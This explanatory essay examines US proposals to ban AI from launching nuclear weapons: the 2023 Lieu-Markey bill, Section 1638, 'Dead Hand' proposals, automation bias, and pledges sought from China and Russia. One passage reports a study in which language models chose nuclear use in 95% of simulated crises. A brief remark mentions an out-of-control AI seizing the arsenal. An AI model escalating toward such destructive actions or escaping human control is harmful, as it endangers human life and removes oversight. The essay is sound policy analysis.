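The Senate committee's ban and the 2023 bill would both outlaw something that no recent administration has said it wants to do, so some sceptics thought legislation was unnecessary. Others shared the sponsors' worry about AI and nuclear weapons but thought Congress was guarding against the wrong danger. The sponsors replied that a promise can change, and that an American commitment might help win similar ones from Russia and China.

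### Redundancy

On 28 April 2023, two days after Lieu introduced the bill, Adi Robertson of the technology site The Verge asked why Congress should forbid something that Pentagon policy already forbade. In *Lawmakers propose banning AI from singlehandedly launching nuclear weapons*, Robertson gave three "logical reasons to affirm the policy": a government commission had recommended such a step, the bill would draw attention to the dangers of current AI, and the sponsors could use it to promote their other work on nuclear weapons.

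Kasperowicz reported in *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand 'human control' in defense policy bill* that military leaders also said they already followed the principle. He cited AI advisers at US Central Command, who wanted software to assess data and offer options while people made the final decisions. But the advisers were talking about tactical decisions, and Central Command runs operations in the Middle East, not the nuclear forces.

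The sponsors did not dispute the policy, but Lieu argued that a law would make it last. IFLScience's *New bill to prevent AI single-handedly launching nuclear weapons proposed in US* quoted him as saying the bill would guarantee human control "no matter what happens in the future". An administration can drop a policy on its own, but it needs Congress to repeal a law.

Events since then support both sides. The Biden and second Trump administrations both promised to keep a human in the loop, so the policy has survived a change of party. But the Trump administration changed the wording, and the State Department removed a similar sentence from its declaration on military AI after only nine months.

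The promise is also fairly new. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* described the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review as probably the first official strategy to discuss AI in any detail, and said its drafters and the leaders who approved it had wanted to include the subject. Officials with other priorities could leave it out of a later review.

This is a good reason to put the policy into law, but the 2023 bill would have done so only in part. It left out the warning, the briefing and the crews' work, all of which the posture review's promise can cover. A later administration could have abandoned the broader promise and said the narrower law was enough. Some of the 2026 bills drew a similar complaint. *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* quotes a critic named González, who called it "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would prohibit the military's use of AI.

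Robertson's remark about publicity was fair. Markey and Lieu had long campaigned against the President's power to start a nuclear war alone, and their press release for the AI bill also mentioned a bill to restrict that power. In a letter to President Biden, they warned against entrusting the world's fate to "just one fallible human". The Washington Times (2023) reported that in November 2023 they joined the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, to show a short film on Capitol Hill about a US-China conflict set off by faulty AI.

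However, a bill is not redundant just because its sponsors want publicity. The two campaigns also had different aims. The AI bill would not have changed the President's sole authority to order a launch, because a launch that one fallible person ordered and specified would have met the bill's requirement for human control.

### How likely an automated launch is

Ian Stewart, executive director of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told the news site Daily Dot that the risk of an AI launching nuclear weapons was "generally overplayed" (Thalen, *Lawmakers introduce legislation to prevent AI from launching a nuke*). Thalen joked in the same article that an out-of-control AI would be unlikely to respect the will of Congress. That is true of a machine that seizes the arsenal, but the bill was aimed at officials who might decide to build and use an automatic launch system.

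*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, an essay on the policy site New Paradigms Forum, calls fully autonomous nuclear weapons "not terribly likely" because the power to launch them is presumably the one national leaders would be least willing to hand to a computer.

The essay acknowledges one apparent exception, a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, built to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the country's leaders. According to the essay, Perimeter was apparently designed to launch the remaining arsenal by itself if its sensors confirmed nuclear strikes and it lost communications. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that the system would instead automatically pass launch authority to a lower-level official. If they are right, even the standard example of an automated launch system left the final decision to a person.

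Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who had designed courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force, feared that new weapons were leaving the President too little time to respond. A submarine-launched missile could arrive in about 15 minutes, half the time a land-based one takes, and a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), they suggested that the President could decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. AI would then detect the attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces.

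They pointed out that this would be much more than a dead man's switch, because the system would act on its own assessment of the threat. Section 4 of the 2023 bill was unclear about preset launch conditions, but it would probably have covered this system, since software that chooses among responses also chooses targets.

Despite its title, the article presented AI as only one of four options. The others were missiles that could better survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on warning of an attack, and weapons placed close enough to rivals to push them into arms control. The two men called AI "no panacea" and wrote that the choice among the options was not their main concern. Two months later, in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) complained that critics had turned the proposal into a straw man. But he still expected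 AI to play a role if shorter warning times forced Presidents to decide before an attack, and he objected to demanding perfection from machines when people make mistakes too.

In March 2024, while the bill was in committee, the pair published a sequel, "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever", in War on the Rocks, the security site that had carried their original article.

The commanders who would run such a system have shown no interest in it. Senior military leaders were sceptical of the 2019 proposal, according to CSIS. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us", as Futurism's *Mutually Assured AI Destruction* reported. Stewart therefore seems right about the United States for now, but his judgment is less reassuring over several decades,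 because Lowther and McGiffin's argument becomes more tempting as warning times shrink.

Other countries may have a different motive for automating nuclear launches. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the war would also destroy the country making the threat. Automation could make the threat more credible because no leader could back down at the last moment.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on more than 100 members of the British Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Everyone read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention, while the rest read that people controlled the launch.

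Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat when it was automated. The politicians were nine points more likely to support backing down when facing the automated threat, although on average they did not find it more believable. The result for politicians is fragile because, if the roughly one hundred politicians were split evenly between the two versions, nine points amounts to four or five people.

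The experiment measured reactions to a threat, so it cannot show whether any government would give a computer the authority to launch, or whether the computer would work. Respondents also learned from the scenario that the system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemies of that and would have a reason to bluff. The findings do suggest why an aggressive state might be tempted to adopt such a system, but a US law would not bind that state.

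### Decision support and the cost of delay

A ban on AI launches would not stop people from starting a nuclear war on bad advice from AI, which some critics think is the more realistic danger. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), researchers and policymakers are so fixated on the fear of an AI launch that they neglect more likely threats.

A nuclear war caused by a software error could begin without breaking any rule in the 2023 bill. Warning software might mistake a harmless signal for a missile attack, and briefing software might then use that false warning to estimate the damage and rank the responses. The President would have only minutes to question several consistent reports that all rested on the same mistake.

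Schwartz and Horowitz call the tendency to trust computers too much "automation bias". They note that early-warning systems gave several false alarms during the Cold War, which could have led to mistaken retaliation if people had not spotted the errors. Those people were useful because they doubted the machine, so an officer who has learned to defer to software is a much weaker safeguard, even if the rules still require the officer's approval.

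In a widely reported King's College London study, language models chose to use nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated international crises, according to AI Frontiers. This is a good reason to distrust their strategic advice, but it is little evidence of how a President would treat that advice, because the models were making the choices themselves. The study also did not test the separate software that picks out missiles in sensor data. On launch authority, the result supports the bill's sponsors, because a model that behaves this way in a simulation should not make the decision in a real crisis.

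The Pentagon is nevertheless moving towards more decision support. Cotton said his forces need AI, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, and Mallory Stewart, a former State Department official for arms control, regarded its arrival in nuclear systems as already settled. The Arms Control Association's *'Skynet' Revisited* examined a $7 billion budget request for modernizing nuclear command. It argued that Pentagon plans would supply the parts of a highly automated system and "progressively diminish the role of humans" in critical decisions. On this view, people could gradually lose influence without anyone deciding to automate a launch.

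Even with a ban on AI launches, competition between states could increase nuclear risks in other ways. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warned in *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) that a state afraid of falling behind might automate more of its nuclear forces or plan to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land. AI-guided conventional weapons could also threaten a rival's nuclear command systems.

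The sponsors sometimes described a broader aim than the one in the bill. In a statement that Common Dreams quoted, Markey said he wanted humans alone to "command, control, and launch" nuclear weapons, but the bill covered only launches and the targeting for them.

A rule for decision support is much harder to write. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees possible benefits from AI in predicting when equipment will need maintenance and in planning operations, but also serious risks, some inherent in machine learning. A total ban would therefore forbid useful tools. Testing each tool would be more sensible but could not settle every question. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and recommends precaution.

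The critics are right that the 2023 bill did not address the more likely route to disaster. But this is an argument for adding further rules, such as the training and access to information that Gillibrand's bill would require. It would count against a launch ban only if the ban drew Congress's attention away from those rules. Speaking to Thalen, the AI commentator Nina Schick made a similar point about AI in general. She welcomed the bill but urged lawmakers not to take their "eye off the ball" while generative AI was already affecting hundreds of millions of people.

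Lowther and McGiffin's article implies the opposite objection, that a rule requiring human approval could take too much time. If a missile could hit Washington in six minutes, the President could be dead before giving an order. An enemy who expected that might be more willing to attack.

Another remedy, besides faster decisions, is to have enough weapons that can survive a first strike. The United States can then retaliate after the attack, and an enemy gains little by killing the President quickly. Lowther and McGiffin listed this as an option but worried that it meant accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger retaliatory forces as the surest protection against automated threats.

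The 2023 bill would have added little delay, because software could still have detected the attack, prepared the options and sent the order. The posture review's promise to require a person at every critical step could slow a response more. Anyone who opposes the bill for the sake of speed should therefore object even more strongly to that promise, which was supposed to make the bill unnecessary. The minutes a person takes to decide are also the only time in which someone could discover that the alarm is false.

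### Influence on Russia and China

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called for a public affirmation of human control, partly, as Robertson explained, to encourage Russia and China to make similar commitments. Even Stewart, who thought the risk was overplayed, told Thalen that a considered US approach could persuade adversaries to adopt similar policies.

China made a commitment before the United States had any law on the subject. Biden and Xi Jinping reached no agreement on AI when they met in November 2023, and Markey said that week that new laws were necessary whatever the two countries agreed. *U.S. wants China to pledge it won't let AI control nuclear weapons* reported that American officials also sought a promise directly from China.

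A year later in Peru, the two presidents agreed that people must stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement quoted in *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide on nuclear weapon use*. Lieu and Markey's bill was still in committee then, and Biden signed Section 1638 the following month.

A US statute therefore cannot have caused Xi's commitment. The commission's advice is a more plausible cause, since it had called for an affirmation and the Biden administration had already made one in the 2022 posture review. But China's pledge coming after the American one does not prove that the American pledge led to it. Xi may have agreed because he did not want to give up control to a machine, or because a promise no one could verify hardly constrained him. The bill may have helped by drawing attention to the issue, but there is no direct evidence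 that it influenced him.

Little seems to have followed at first. CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, wrote in May that Trump and Xi had not discussed AI in depth when they met in South Korea the previous October, and that no further talks had taken place. It urged Trump to reaffirm the commitment to human control and to have experts work on AI in nuclear operations.

On 15 September 2026, the week before Trump and Xi were due to meet, Lieu and Markey asked Trump to get Xi to commit China to "the same principle that the United States already follows", according to IANS's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026). They wrote that the United States "already requires" that AI not compromise nuclear safeguards or the principle of a human in the loop, and they cited Section 1638.

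That overstates the law, because Section 1638 only declares what AI "should not" do. Lieu's office said that he and Markey had written the section, so they had good reason to know that it wasn't binding. The stronger wording is understandable in a letter meant to win a concession from China, but it conflicts with their case for the bill, since the sceptics of 2023 would have a much better argument today if the United States already had a binding requirement.

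IANS noted that Lieu and Markey's letter contained no accusation that China lets AI launch nuclear weapons and no details of China's launch systems. Lieu and Markey asked for a promise without showing that China would have to change anything to keep it.

There is less sign of influence on Russia. Lowther and McGiffin cited a former commander of its missile forces who said Perimeter still worked and had been improved. In 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz still used Russia as their main example of a country that might automate nuclear launches.

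Horowitz, who presented the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive in 2023, and Schwartz propose a binding agreement among nuclear powers that would also require each to write the ban into domestic law. They admit that compliance might be impossible to verify, since no government would willingly share the code that runs its nuclear forces. A public law would not solve that problem, but a government that wanted to break its promise would first have to change the law or be seen to violate it.
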